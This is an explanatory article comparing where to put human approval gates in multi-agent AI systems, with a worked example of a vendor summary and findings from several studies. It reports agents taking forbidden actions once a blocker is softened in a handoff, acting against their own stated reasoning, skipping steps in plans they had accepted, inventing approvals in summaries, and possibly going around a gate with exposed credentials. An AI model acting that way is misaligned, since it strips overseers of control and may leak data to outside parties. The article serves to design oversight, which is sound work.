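# Where to place human approval points in multi-agent systems: plan, handoff, tool-call, verification and terminal gates compared

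## How a multi-agent system works and where a person can stop it

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents share one task. Some of their work, such as drafts, notes and calculations, stays inside the software, but they can also act outside it, for example by sending an e-mail, making a payment or changing a live program. A gate is a point where the system stops until a person approves, edits or rejects what the system shows them. The system's designer must decide whether to have gates and where to put them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, found that most of these workflows connect the model's output to outside actions without an explicit human step.

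### Agents, tools and roles

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in a loop. It reads the state of the task, chooses a step, takes it, reads the result and chooses again. Definitions vary, but according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, agents usually plan and act with some independence over several steps.

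A language model only produces text, so it needs tools to act. A tool might search a database, run a command or send an e-mail. To use one, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies its inputs (the "arguments"). The surrounding program then runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Before running the tool, the program can wait for a person to approve the call.

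Work in a multi-agent system usually falls into four roles. The planner breaks the task into steps, the supervisor assigns them, workers carry them out, and the critic checks the work. One agent can hold more than one role. In Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026), for instance, a single manager agent writes the plan, hands out the work, checks progress after each round and revises the plan if the team gets stuck. The critic is usually a separate agent so that agents don't check their own work, which *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) calls the maker-checker split. Some systems have no supervisor. IMDA describes sequential set-ups, where each agent's output becomes the next one's input, and swarms, where agents work at the same time and pass tasks to one another as needed.

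Agents pass work to each other through a handoff, which is a message or document that describes the work so far. The receiving agent often has little other information about the work.

### The running example and its graph

A user asks the system to send a redacted summary about a vendor to an outside partner before a deadline. The planner writes the steps and the supervisor assigns them. One worker checks company policy and finds that external sharing requires a security review and that the approval is missing. A second worker has the job of redacting and sending the summary. A critic checks the redaction.

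This example adapts one from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The original has a reviewer, a handoff and an executor; the planner, supervisor and critic are additions.

The missing approval is a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. Sun and colleagues break a blocker into four parts, which in this case are:

- the stop itself (do not send)
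- the unmet condition (security approval)
- the authority who can resolve it (the security team)
- a safe fallback (ask for the approval)

In their experiments blockers often lost their force in a handoff, even when the text still mentioned the problem.

An agent graph is a diagram of a multi-agent system. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows, with one entry and one or more exits. An arrow can be direct, conditional, parallel or a loop. A node can be, for example, a model, a tool, a router that picks a branch, or a human, and a gate is a human node.

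In the vendor example, the entry leads to the planner, and the planner leads to the supervisor. Three arrows leave the supervisor. The first goes to the policy worker, which returns its finding to the supervisor. The second goes to the redaction worker, which passes its draft to the critic. If the critic fails the draft, a loop arrow returns it to the redaction worker. If the critic passes it, the worker makes the tool call that sends the e-mail, and the run ends. The third arrow goes to the fallback, where the system asks the security team for approval and sends nothing.

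Because the approval is missing, the run should take the fallback route. But the graph still includes the path to the e-mail, and the run can follow it if the redaction worker treats the policy finding as a formality. A graph shows where work can go, so in systems like Microsoft's, where the manager picks the next agent each round, it has to show an arrow from the manager to every specialist.

### How a run pauses

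Stopping a program for a few seconds is easy. A reviewer may take a few days, though, and the run has to survive that.

The company LangChain describes how its agent library, LangGraph, pauses a run for human review. When the code reaches a pause, the library suspends the run and saves its complete state under an identifier. It shows the reviewer whatever the designer chose, such as a question, a draft or a proposed tool call, and waits with no time limit. When the answer arrives under the same identifier, the library reloads the state and gives the answer to the step that paused.

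The system doesn't need to keep running while it waits for approval. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its software kit for agents, shows how to save the paused state to a file or database, shut the process down and resume it later. In a multi-agent system, the request may come from an agent running inside another agent. The guide explains that all such requests appear together on the outermost run, so the reviewer doesn't have to know how the agents are nested. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* allows for waits of months or years, and recommends a time limit after which the request goes to someone more senior or fails.

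The saved state does not update while the system is paused, so LangChain advises developers to re-read outside facts, such as a price or a policy, after a long wait and before acting on them. In the vendor example, the deadline could pass or the security team could grant the approval during a weekend pause.

When LangGraph resumes after a pause, it restarts the paused node from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs twice. If a node sent the e-mail and then requested approval, the partner would get the summary before anyone had reviewed it, and a second copy after the reviewer answered. Actions with outside effects should therefore come after the pause. When Cloudflare resumes code that an agent wrote, it also runs the code again, but it takes the results of completed calls from a log.

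A reviewer can normally approve what they are shown, edit it or reject it. The run continues after an approval or an edit, and it can also continue after a rejection. In LangChain's tool for reviewing tool calls, for example, the model receives the rejection with the reviewer's comments and can then try something else. LangChain also warns against heavy edits, because they may cause the model to rethink its approach and run the tool again.

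An approval means little later unless someone can reconstruct what it covered. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing a fixed snapshot of the evidence with each decision. For an edit, the system records digital fingerprints of the original, the change and the result, and the action can use only the resulting version.

### The five gates

A **plan gate** comes after the planner has written the steps and before any agent carries one out. Microsoft offers it as an option. The person can approve the plan or write feedback for the manager to use in planning again.

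A **handoff gate** sits between the agent that sends a handoff and the agent that receives it. In Microsoft's framework, a designer can turn on human review for individual agents. A reviewed agent's output goes first to a person, who either approves it or returns it to that agent with comments. A plan passed from planner to supervisor is also a handoff, but "plan gate" is a clearer name for a gate at that point.

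A **tool-call gate** comes immediately before a tool call runs. The designer lists the tools that need approval, and LangChain's version can also test the call's arguments. For example, an e-mail to a colleague could be sent without approval, while an e-mail to an outside address waits for it.

At a **verification gate**, a person confirms or overrules the critic's verdict and can send the work back for another round. A **terminal gate** comes at the end of the run, before the result is released, merged or accepted.

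The table shows where each gate falls in the vendor example. It assumes that the run reaches each gate on the path that leads to the e-mail, and that the tool-call gate requires approval before the e-mail is sent.

| Gate | What the reviewer sees | What has already happened | What can still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The proposed steps: check policy, redact, send | Planning | Everything |
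| Handoff (supervisor to redaction worker) | The message the redaction worker is about to receive, with the policy finding as that message words it | Planning and the policy check | Everything; the redaction has not begun |
| Tool call (send e-mail) | The tool's name and arguments: recipient, text, attachment | The policy check, the redaction and the critic's check | Everything, until the reviewer approves; the e-mail cannot be recalled |
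| Verification | The critic's verdict and the draft it concerns | The policy check, the redaction and the critic's check | The draft, through another round of redaction |
| Terminal | The finished summary, ready to go | All the work, including any outside effects of earlier tool calls | The release, but not those earlier effects |

At the plan gate, nobody knows yet that the security approval is missing, because the policy check has been planned but not run. At the later gates, the system has that information, but the reviewer sees it only if the designer puts it on the screen. For example, the arguments of an e-mail tool don't normally include a policy finding.

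Where a gate sits is a separate choice from how often it stops the run. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that ask before every consequential action, and others that run alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible step or low confidence. IMDA has a similar scale, which runs from a person approving every step to a person only observing, perhaps auditing the actions afterwards.

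### Gates that are easy to confuse

The verification gate and the terminal gate both come late, and in the vendor example the reviewer would see much the same document at each. At the verification gate, the reviewer decides whether the critic judged the redaction correctly. The reviewer may fail a draft that the critic passed, or pass one that it failed, and either way the system still has work to do. At the terminal gate, the reviewer decides whether the summary should leave the company. The critic checked only for text that should have been blacked out, so a perfectly redacted summary could still be missing an approval.

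*Do More Agents Help?* (2026) describes a team of agents that answers questions from GAIA, a test set for AI assistants. A solver produces the answer, a verifier checks it, and a writer prepares the final output. A verification gate would go between the verifier and the writer, where a person could send the answer back to the solver. A terminal gate would go after the writer.

Sometimes two gates are in the same place. Bindschaedler and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that proposes a change to a shared program. A reviewer looks at the changed lines and the test results, then approves the merge, which adds the change to the protected version. The merge is both a tool call and the release of the finished work, so one approval covers both. Bindschaedler and colleagues class the merge as irreversible because it has an outside effect that the system cannot cleanly undo by itself.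 E-mails and payments are irreversible in the same sense.

The vendor example works the same way, as long as "the result" means the summary sent to the partner. Sending the summary is both the last tool call and the release of the result, so the tool-call gate and the terminal gate are the same point. The designer still has to decide how much to show the approver there, from just the recipient and attachment to the whole record of the run.

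The tool-call gate and the terminal gate no longer coincide if anything leaves the system before the e-mail. If the redaction worker uploads the draft to a folder that the partner can open, a tool-call gate on uploads would stop it, while a terminal gate would come after the draft was already shared. The two gates also differ if the designer treats the supervisor's closing report to the user as the result. The terminal gate then comes after the e-mail, and the reviewer is approving an account of something that has already happened.

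### What the choice turns on

The five gates differ in three ways. The first is coverage, or whether every route to an action passes through a suitable gate. The graph above has only one route to the e-mail, but a real system may give the same e-mail tool to several agents, or leave the e-mail password where an agent can use it to bypass the gate.

Mistakes also become harder to repair as the work proceeds. Discarding a plan wastes a little computing time, discarding a finished redaction wastes more, and once the partner has the summary, repair may be impossible.

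Finally, approval points differ in how much a reviewer can judge well. Reviewers need different knowledge and different amounts of time to assess a three-line plan, a policy memo, the arguments of a tool call or a complete document. The number of requests also matters, because people tend to look less closely as approvals repeat, which is known as approval fatigue.

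## The case for approving the plan before work starts

At a plan gate, a person makes one decision before any agent acts. In the vendor example, the plan is three lines long: check policy, redact, send. The user who asked for the summary can read it in seconds, and knows better than any agent whether this is the right partner and whether the summary should include prices. If the plan is wrong, the user can correct it by editing one line.

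*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for a research prototype from Microsoft. It calls the practice co-planning, which aims to save the user more time later than it takes at the start. A vague request can mean one thing to the user and another to the agent, and a written plan exposes the difference before a run that may last hours. The user may also know something about the method that the agent doesn't. An agent asked to buy a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells it. In some fields the user is the better planner. A user who has seen the plan can also watch the run less closely.

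Software developers already work this way, partly because correcting an agent halfway through is hard. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put effort into planning to reduce later review and repair. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a long project, because it would make an important technical choice, forget it hours later and choose differently. Another found that redirecting an agent didn't get it back on track, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

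### How Magentic-UI's planning loop works

Magentic-UI has an orchestrator, which is both planner and supervisor, and workers that browse the web, write and run code, and handle files. A run goes as follows:

1. The user types a request. If it is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question.
2. The orchestrator drafts a list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will carry it out.
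3. The user edits the steps, comments on them, asks for a new plan or accepts. After edits or comments the orchestrator writes an updated plan, and the exchange continues until the user explicitly accepts.
4. During the run, the orchestrator repeatedly fills in a "progress ledger". It records whether the current step is complete, whether the plan needs to change, and which agent should act next.
5. If the plan needs to change, the orchestrator goes back to planning and asks the user to approve the new version.

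The plan for making a spreadsheet of recent papers has two steps. The web agent finds the papers, and the coding agent writes the file. On three of the four test sets that Mozannar and colleagues used, the median plan also had two steps, and the longest had nine.

The designers wrote plans as plain sentences because people can read and edit them easily. A plan written as a program could express more. For instance, a list of sentences has no branches, so "send if approved, otherwise ask" has to fit inside a single step.

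### What the 2025 tests measured

Mozannar and colleagues ran their tests in April and May 2025 on models that are now far behind the best, so the scores are out of date, but one result still gets attention because the gain was so large. The system completed 30.3% of 162 GAIA tasks when it worked alone. When a second language model played the user and was given the human-written solution plan that comes with each task, the system completed 51.9%. When the simulated user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, the system completed 42.6%.

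The test does not show how much of that 21.6-percentage-point gain came from the plan gate, because no version had plan feedback alone. The simulated user commented on plans, but it also helped when the agents got stuck, which happened in 10% of tasks in the version that scored 51.9%. In 18% of tasks, the system produced no answer and the simulated user gave one itself. Those answers could account for much of the gain if most of them were right. The simulated user was also an unusual reviewer, since it already had a correct plan for every task. The researchers tuned its prompt so that it would guide the agents without giving away the answer, but it still gave the answer away in 6% of the tasks where the system produced an answer.

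Twelve real people also tried the system for an hour each. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven described editing plans before the run, usually to add their own preferences, which is consistent with the case for the gate. Four said that the system followed plans faithfully, but three complained that it had ignored their changes. Five found the plans wordy or said that a single step contained several ideas.

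Ten of the twelve users also tried to change the plan while the system was running, with mixed success. Some decisions came up only after they saw what the agents had found. For these users, one early approval was useful but not enough.

### What happened when people edited plans

A larger experiment tested the effects of involving people in planning and in execution separately. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an assistant that wrote a plan and then carried it out. About half the participants could edit the plan by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the rest had to take it as written. In each half, about half the people could check and correct each action before it ran, while the rest let the assistant run by itself, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

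The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final result was correct. The last four columns of the table give the share of correct results in each group.

| Task | Plan as written | Plan after editing | No involvement | Run only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
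| 3. Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed the average success rate, but the individual tasks are more informative. In task 1, the plan put both currency exchanges into one step, and the assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so the second exchange never happened. Nobody who had to use the plan as written got a correct result. Participants who could edit it were able to split the step, and some did, but only 10% to 13% of them got both exchanges done.

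Editing lowered the average quality of the plans in tasks 3 to 6. Task 3's plan was already flawed because its last step matched none of the assistant's tools. The plans for tasks 4 to 6 already had the top score, so editing could only maintain or lower their quality. The drop in quality mattered most in the alarm task, where the success rate fell from 0.95 when people were not involved to 0.75 when they could edit the plan but not check the actions.

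Task 6 had a sound plan that included asking the user to choose an itinerary. While carrying out the plan, the assistant chose one itself, usually the wrong one. Editing the plan beforehand couldn't prevent this error because it arose only during execution. People who could check each action got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else.

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who had to use the plans as written, only 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed ones in tasks 1 to 3. The researchers suspect that the neat, numbered format made bad plans look convincing. Runs with better plans did succeed more often, with success rates of 1.8% for the worst-rated plans and 66.7% for the best. However, most of the worst-rated plans came from the currency task, so the difference partly reflects that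 task. Of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 still went wrong.

The experiment does not settle whether plan gates work. It used a single GPT-3.5 agent in a simulated environment, and nobody could change the plan once the run had started. The participants also worked from instructions that someone else had written, so they had no preferences or private knowledge to add. The flaw in the currency plan was a breach of a formatting rule, which tested whether people could debug a plan. The case for plan gates rests more on people's ability to judge goals and methods.

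### How developers review plans in 2026

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) come closer to testing that ability in *Waypoint*. They first interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write for them. Six described skimming plans, limiting their reading time or just approving them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the code. One spent under five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line.

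Even a careful reviewer can approve a flawed plan, because the plan may rest on unstated assumptions. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The agent had missed the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki.

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that makes such premises visible. The agent has to list its assumptions, the evidence for each and the sources it couldn't reach. It also has to flag unusual decisions and write criteria for judging whether the work is complete. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents.

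With Waypoint, the developers made more substantial requests. They asked for tests or other evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times, compared with 7. Reviewing and revising took longer, averaging 18.0 minutes versus 8.2. Seven of the 32 sessions contained no comment or request.

The developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan by itself, but they did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. The quiz had only three questions and few developers took it, so it could have missed a real difference. Still, a format that raises confidence without a measurable gain in understanding is a risk at an approval gate, because reviewers approve plans they feel confident about.

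The researchers then had agents implement all 32 plans without human intervention. Every result passed all the tests of the original request, as did 16 results that agents produced without a plan. On tasks with requirements this clear, reviewing the plan made no difference that those tests could detect. The benefit was in what the developers added, which tests of the original request wouldn't cover. One developer, for example, specified that deleted items should stay in the trash for 30 days and that the screen should show how many days were left.

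Approval rates are weak evidence of how well people review plans. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding system in which engineers approve a plan before any code is written. The engineers approved 82% of the plans it successfully generated. That may be because the plans were good or because the engineers didn't read them closely.

### What the plan gate cannot see

In the vendor example, the user reviews the plan before the policy check runs. No one knows yet that the security approval is missing, so the user makes no mistake by approving "check policy, redact, send".

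A careful reviewer could add a condition that the agents send the e-mail only if the policy check finds nothing outstanding, and otherwise ask the security team. Waypoint's format encourages this. If the existing code offers no evidence for an assumption, the agent must link it to a later check or state what follows if it is false, so "no further approval is needed" would appear as a guess. But the condition is only an instruction and doesn't lock the e-mail tool, so it protects the company only if the agents follow it.

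Agents often don't follow plans exactly. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which coding agents tried to fix software faults. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, fix it, and check the fix. Agents skipped or reordered stages, some models more than others. GPT-5 mini often left out the reproduction test on easier problems. Devstral-small kept writing the test first even when told to fix the fault before writing it. On a harder set of problems, compliance with the plan fell by 13% on average.

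Part of the reason may be that the plan sits at the start of a text that keeps growing as the agent works, so its influence fades. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models. But departing from the plan sometimes helped. In some cases, an agent that followed the plan wrote a faulty test and kept failing it, while the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug.

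Liu and colleagues also found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan, and that adding sensible steps near the start could make some models perform worse. This is consistent with the experiment by He and colleagues, in which editing did damage. A reviewer can add a step that looks prudent and get a worse result. But in Liu and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote the plans and no user approved them.

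The Waypoint study followed approved requests through to the finished code. The developers had added 51 commitments that the researchers could check, and the agents kept 42 of them. They kept 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from the ordinary ones, although the two sets contained different kinds of request. Of the seven broken commitments in the ordinary plans, six concerned tests, final checks or incremental delivery that never took place. One developer had asked the agent to compare the final result with every requirement, but the agent never did so, even though the step was in the accepted plan. The vendor plan also depends on a check before the final action.

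People may be least likely to notice departures from a plan after they have approved it. At least five developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done and used it to judge the output. One practitioner interviewed for Waypoint barely reviewed finished code, reasoning that the plan had already shown it. One claimed advantage of co-planning is that people can watch the run less closely, but this is only an advantage if the agents follow the plan.

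### Reopening the gate when the plan changes

If a supervisor can revise the plan without going back to the user, the user's approval soon applies to an outdated plan. The usual answer is to reopen the gate whenever the plan changes in a way that matters. Magentic-UI does this when the orchestrator replans. Felder and colleagues recommend a broader rule that requires new approval when the scope, the assumptions or the supporting evidence change.

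The broader rule is better because the reasons for approving a plan can disappear while its steps stay the same. In the vendor example, the policy worker reports that the security approval is missing, but the plan is still "check policy, redact, send". If the supervisor marks the policy check as complete and moves on, nothing triggers a replan and the user isn't told. In Magentic-UI, the trigger is the orchestrator's judgement that the plan needs to change, so an orchestrator that misreads the finding also fails to reopen the gate. A trigger based on changed steps would also have missed the assistant that chose the itinerary in He and colleagues' experiment, since it never revised its plan.

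A safer rule would stop the run whenever a step reports an unmet condition, whether or not an agent thinks the plan has to change. The surrounding program could enforce this rule if the policy worker had to record its result in a fixed field, such as "approval required: yes; approval present: no", instead of in a sentence that another agent has to interpret.

Timing matters too. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent asks the user about any unresolved choice with serious consequences before doing work that depends on the answer. The agent itself reviews "material adjustments" made during the run, and only before it reports its result. That may be adequate for a research report, which the agent can still correct, but an e-mail to an outside partner would already have been sent.

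Each time the system reopens the plan, the user has another decision to make. On WebGames, a set of web puzzles, Magentic-UI replanned in 52.9% of tasks. The pages show clearly when a puzzle is solved, so the agents kept trying new approaches until they succeeded. Three of the twelve participants in the user study thought it excessive to approve a plan change they had just asked for. One of those three had also complained that the system ignored changes, which is a reason to keep the second approval. Showing only what has changed would make that approval quicker, and three participants asked for plan changes to be easier to see.

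For the vendor summary, reopening the plan once would be enough, provided this happened after the policy check and before the redaction worker started, and the user could see the policy finding as well as the remaining steps. The user would then be approving both the rest of the plan and what one agent has found and is about to pass to another, as at a handoff gate.

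## The case for approving handoffs between agents

Some mistakes can happen only when at least two agents are involved. In the vendor example, the policy worker could find that the security approval is missing but leave this out of its report. It could report the gap, but the supervisor could think it concerns a different document. The supervisor could understand the report but still tell the redaction worker that the approval will follow later. Or the supervisor could expect the redaction worker to ask the security team, while the redaction worker assumes someone already has. Any of these mistakes could let the e-mail go out, and the plan the user approved would still look fine.

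*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats a failure as multi-agent when it arises from two or more agents interacting. A handoff gate places a person at that interaction, where they can still correct a mistake by changing only a line of text.

### How many failures happen between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known count of these systems' failures by type. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts the failures in 1,642 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 modes, grouped into three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. Six human experts took part in the analysis, and a language model labelled the full set of runs. Misalignment between agents accounts for about 32% of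 the failures.

That figure overestimates what a handoff gate could catch, because its largest part, 13.2 percentage points, comes from agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning. For example, an agent might conclude that "approval is missing" and send the e-mail anyway. A person who had read the message that agent received would have found nothing wrong. Without those cases, the figure is about 19%. Withheld information, the most obvious reason to inspect messages, accounts for only 0.85%.

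*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches MAST's three failure categories to three places for human judgement: the instructions each agent gets, the handoffs, and the criteria for accepting the joint result. But a failure's category doesn't determine where a person could have noticed it.

The low figure for withheld information may also hide a related problem, agents' failure to ask for information. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had its own files and worked for a different person or organisation. Whether an agent contacted another depended mostly on whether the task's wording named what the other agent held. In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, although another agent had it and would have been listed in the directory.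 A handoff gate would miss this kind of failure because there is no handoff to review.

Two of their other findings support the gate. When agents delegated work, they frequently changed the limits that came with it, such as a price ceiling or an approval requirement. No agent in any run went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. The agents ran on recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents inside one company may have more shared information than these did, but the redaction worker in the vendor example has little information besides the supervisor's message, so it will probably accept any claim about the approval in that message.

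However, an error in a message is a poor reason on its own to stop a run. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined debates, in which several agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading each other's. Of 3,211 failed debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from an earlier mistake, but 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates also contained at least one error. The largest difference was in wrong framings that persisted, which appeared in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. A reviewer who rejected every flawed message would stop many runs that would have succeeded, so it is better to stop only the messages whose errors the next agent has no way to discover.

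The shape of the agent graph affects where such errors arise. In *AGENTCOLLABBENCH*, Mazumder, Dipta and colleagues (2026) built 900 software and data engineering tasks and ran them on four small models. In one test, they planted a unique string, such as the name of a data source, and recorded how far it travelled through the team. It got 94.0% of the way on average with the best model and 62.6% with the worst. The shape of the graph explained 7% to 40% of the variation.

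Losses were worst at agents that received several handoffs. In one example from Mazumder and colleagues, a configuration agent passes on the name of a verified software image, and a security agent, working from other information, names a different one. The deployment agent combines the two reports into a valid file that omits the verified image. An agent that weighs competing inputs tends to drop a requirement that only one of them carries, and no agent in a straight chain has to combine inputs this way. Each task was written for a particular graph, so some of the measured effect may come from the tasks. The result still suggests putting a gate after a merge. In the vendor example, the supervisor combines the user's deadline, the plan and the policy finding, and only the finding contains a reason to stop.

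### How a blocker becomes a caveat

The experiment by Sun and colleagues shows this loss in detail. Each of its 1,296 episodes, run on six model configurations, had three stages:

1. A reviewing agent read the full record and identified the blocker. Every episode in the analysis was one where it got this right.
2. A model wrote the handoff, under one of several conditions.
3. An executor chose an action. It saw the handoff, the goal, some notes about the situation and the possible actions, but not the policy record or the true state of the approval.

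The tasks involved things such as restricted documents, customer data and outside sharing. Nobody granted an approval partway through, so a blocker that was valid at the start stayed valid. Sun and colleagues called a blocker "deactivated" if the handoff turned it into a caveat, postponed it, left it out or dropped details the next agent needed to respect it. The table gives the main conditions.

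| How the handoff treated the blocker | Episodes | Deactivated | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward directly (all controls) | 336 | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out ("ownership deferral") | 120 | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a similar case or an old exception | 120 | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 72 | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Followed repeated assurances of low risk | 72 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
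| Summarised it over several steps ("multihop compression") | 72 | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept the fields | 72 | 27.8% | 0% |

Multihop compression damaged nearly every handoff but led to about half as many forbidden actions as ownership deferral. One plausible reason is that a bare summary gives the executor less information, while a deferral such as "Approval will be handled downstream" sounds like permission to continue.

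The researchers designed each condition to produce a particular distortion, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary systems fail. They also instructed the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative, to respect an explicit blocker and to treat a caveat as non-blocking. An executor that read "the approval is a formality" and sent the file was therefore following instructions. The experiment is better evidence about whether the handoff still contains an explicit blocker than about how agents react to caveats in general.

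Models also differed widely. With all conditions pooled, DS-V4-Pro in thinking mode took a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. GPT-5.4-mini never did, although 22.7% of the handoffs in its episodes lost the blocker. In a smaller follow-up on seven other configurations, GPT-5.4 without thinking lost the blocker in 2.9% of episodes and took no forbidden actions.

Sun and colleagues then tried repairing 64 handoffs by inserting all four fields of the blocker. They ran the unrepaired and repaired versions through two executor routes, for 128 runs per version. Without the repair, the executor recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2%. With it, recognition rose to 99.2% and forbidden actions fell to zero. The repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with the fallback, so part of the improvement may have come from simply telling the executor to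 do something else.

Of the fields in the handoff, the stop label did the most to prevent forbidden actions. When the researchers left out the condition, the authority or the fallback, the executor took no forbidden actions. When they left out the stop label, forbidden actions came back in 7.0% of runs and recognition fell to 40.6%. In a separate test with newly written handoffs and 64 episodes per version, the stop label by itself cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while stating only the unmet condition cut them to 73.4%. Telling the next agent that an approval was missing made little difference without also telling it what followed from that.

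Privacy limits weaken in much the same way. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which a conversation contained both facts and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". They scored how well summaries preserved the limits, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (word for word). Open-ended summaries scored about 0.80. Capping summaries at 25 words lowered the score to about 0.57, but the summaries still kept almost all the facts needed for the task.

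The wording of the limit also mattered when the next agent wrote for an outside audience. With GPT-5-mini, the private detail leaked in 73% of cases when the limit was vague, such as "use discretion". An explicit limit kept leaks below 15% on all three models in the study.

Handoffs can also contain rules that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examines the summaries that an agent writes for itself when its working text grows too long and the system discards most of the history. These summaries are effectively handoffs, because the successor knows the task only from the summary. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries on new test cases contained an invented restriction, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a false approval. These rates are minimums, because the two AI readers that confirmed the cases read only summaries that a rule-based filter had flagged.

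In one case, Ben Mehta approved a renaming and then withdrew his approval. The summary reported that he had approved it with a condition, and the successor agent went ahead with the renaming in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did so in none. Over a larger set of such cases, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though in a later set the drop was only from 17 to 11 in 48. The models were small and there were few cases. False approvals were rare, but they are the error most likely to lead an agent to send a forbidden e-mail.

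Invented restrictions did less damage and were easy to fix. The agents' standing instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence on where approval requirements come from, and the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before. A designer should try that kind of fix before asking a person to read every summary.

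### What a handoff gate should show

The easiest gate to build shows the reviewer the outgoing message and asks for a yes or no. That isn't enough, and a theorem in Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, explains why. Let x be the true state of affairs, C(x) the set of decisions that are valid in that state, and Ω(x) what the decision-maker sees. A rule for deciding from what is on the screen can always be right if and only if, for every possible view y,

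∩ C(x) over all x with Ω(x) = y is not empty.

All situations that look the same must share at least one valid decision. If k situations look the same and share no valid decision, even the best random choice is guaranteed to be right only one time in k. The theorem applies to people as well as models.

Suppose the supervisor's message says that the security approval is a formality. The message could read the same whether or not the security team has agreed that redacted summaries may go out before the paperwork is complete. If the deadline matters, the right decision is to release the message if the team has agreed and hold it if not, so a reviewer who sees only the message has to guess. The reviewer could call the security team, but then the call would settle the matter without any help from the gate's screen.

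The gate should therefore show the source finding beside the outgoing message, lined up by the four fields. For the vendor summary, the screen might look like this:

| Field | What the policy worker found | What the supervisor is about to send |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Do not send | Send before the deadline |
| Unmet condition | Security approval is missing | Approval is a formality and will follow |
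| Authority | Security team | Not named |
| Safe fallback | Ask for approval | None |

Most people could see the problem in a few seconds by comparing two short texts and deciding whether the meaning has changed. They don't need to know how to redact a document or whether the summary is good. Few approval decisions are that narrow, which is the best argument for having a person approve handoffs.

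The screen should include the exact policy passage on which the finding rests, because the policy worker may have misread it. It should also show the source of any permission claimed in the message, including who gave it and whether it still holds. Checking only that every blocker in the source appears in the message would not catch Chu's false approvals. Where the sender has combined several reports, the reviewer needs to see the one containing an objection, even if the others agree.

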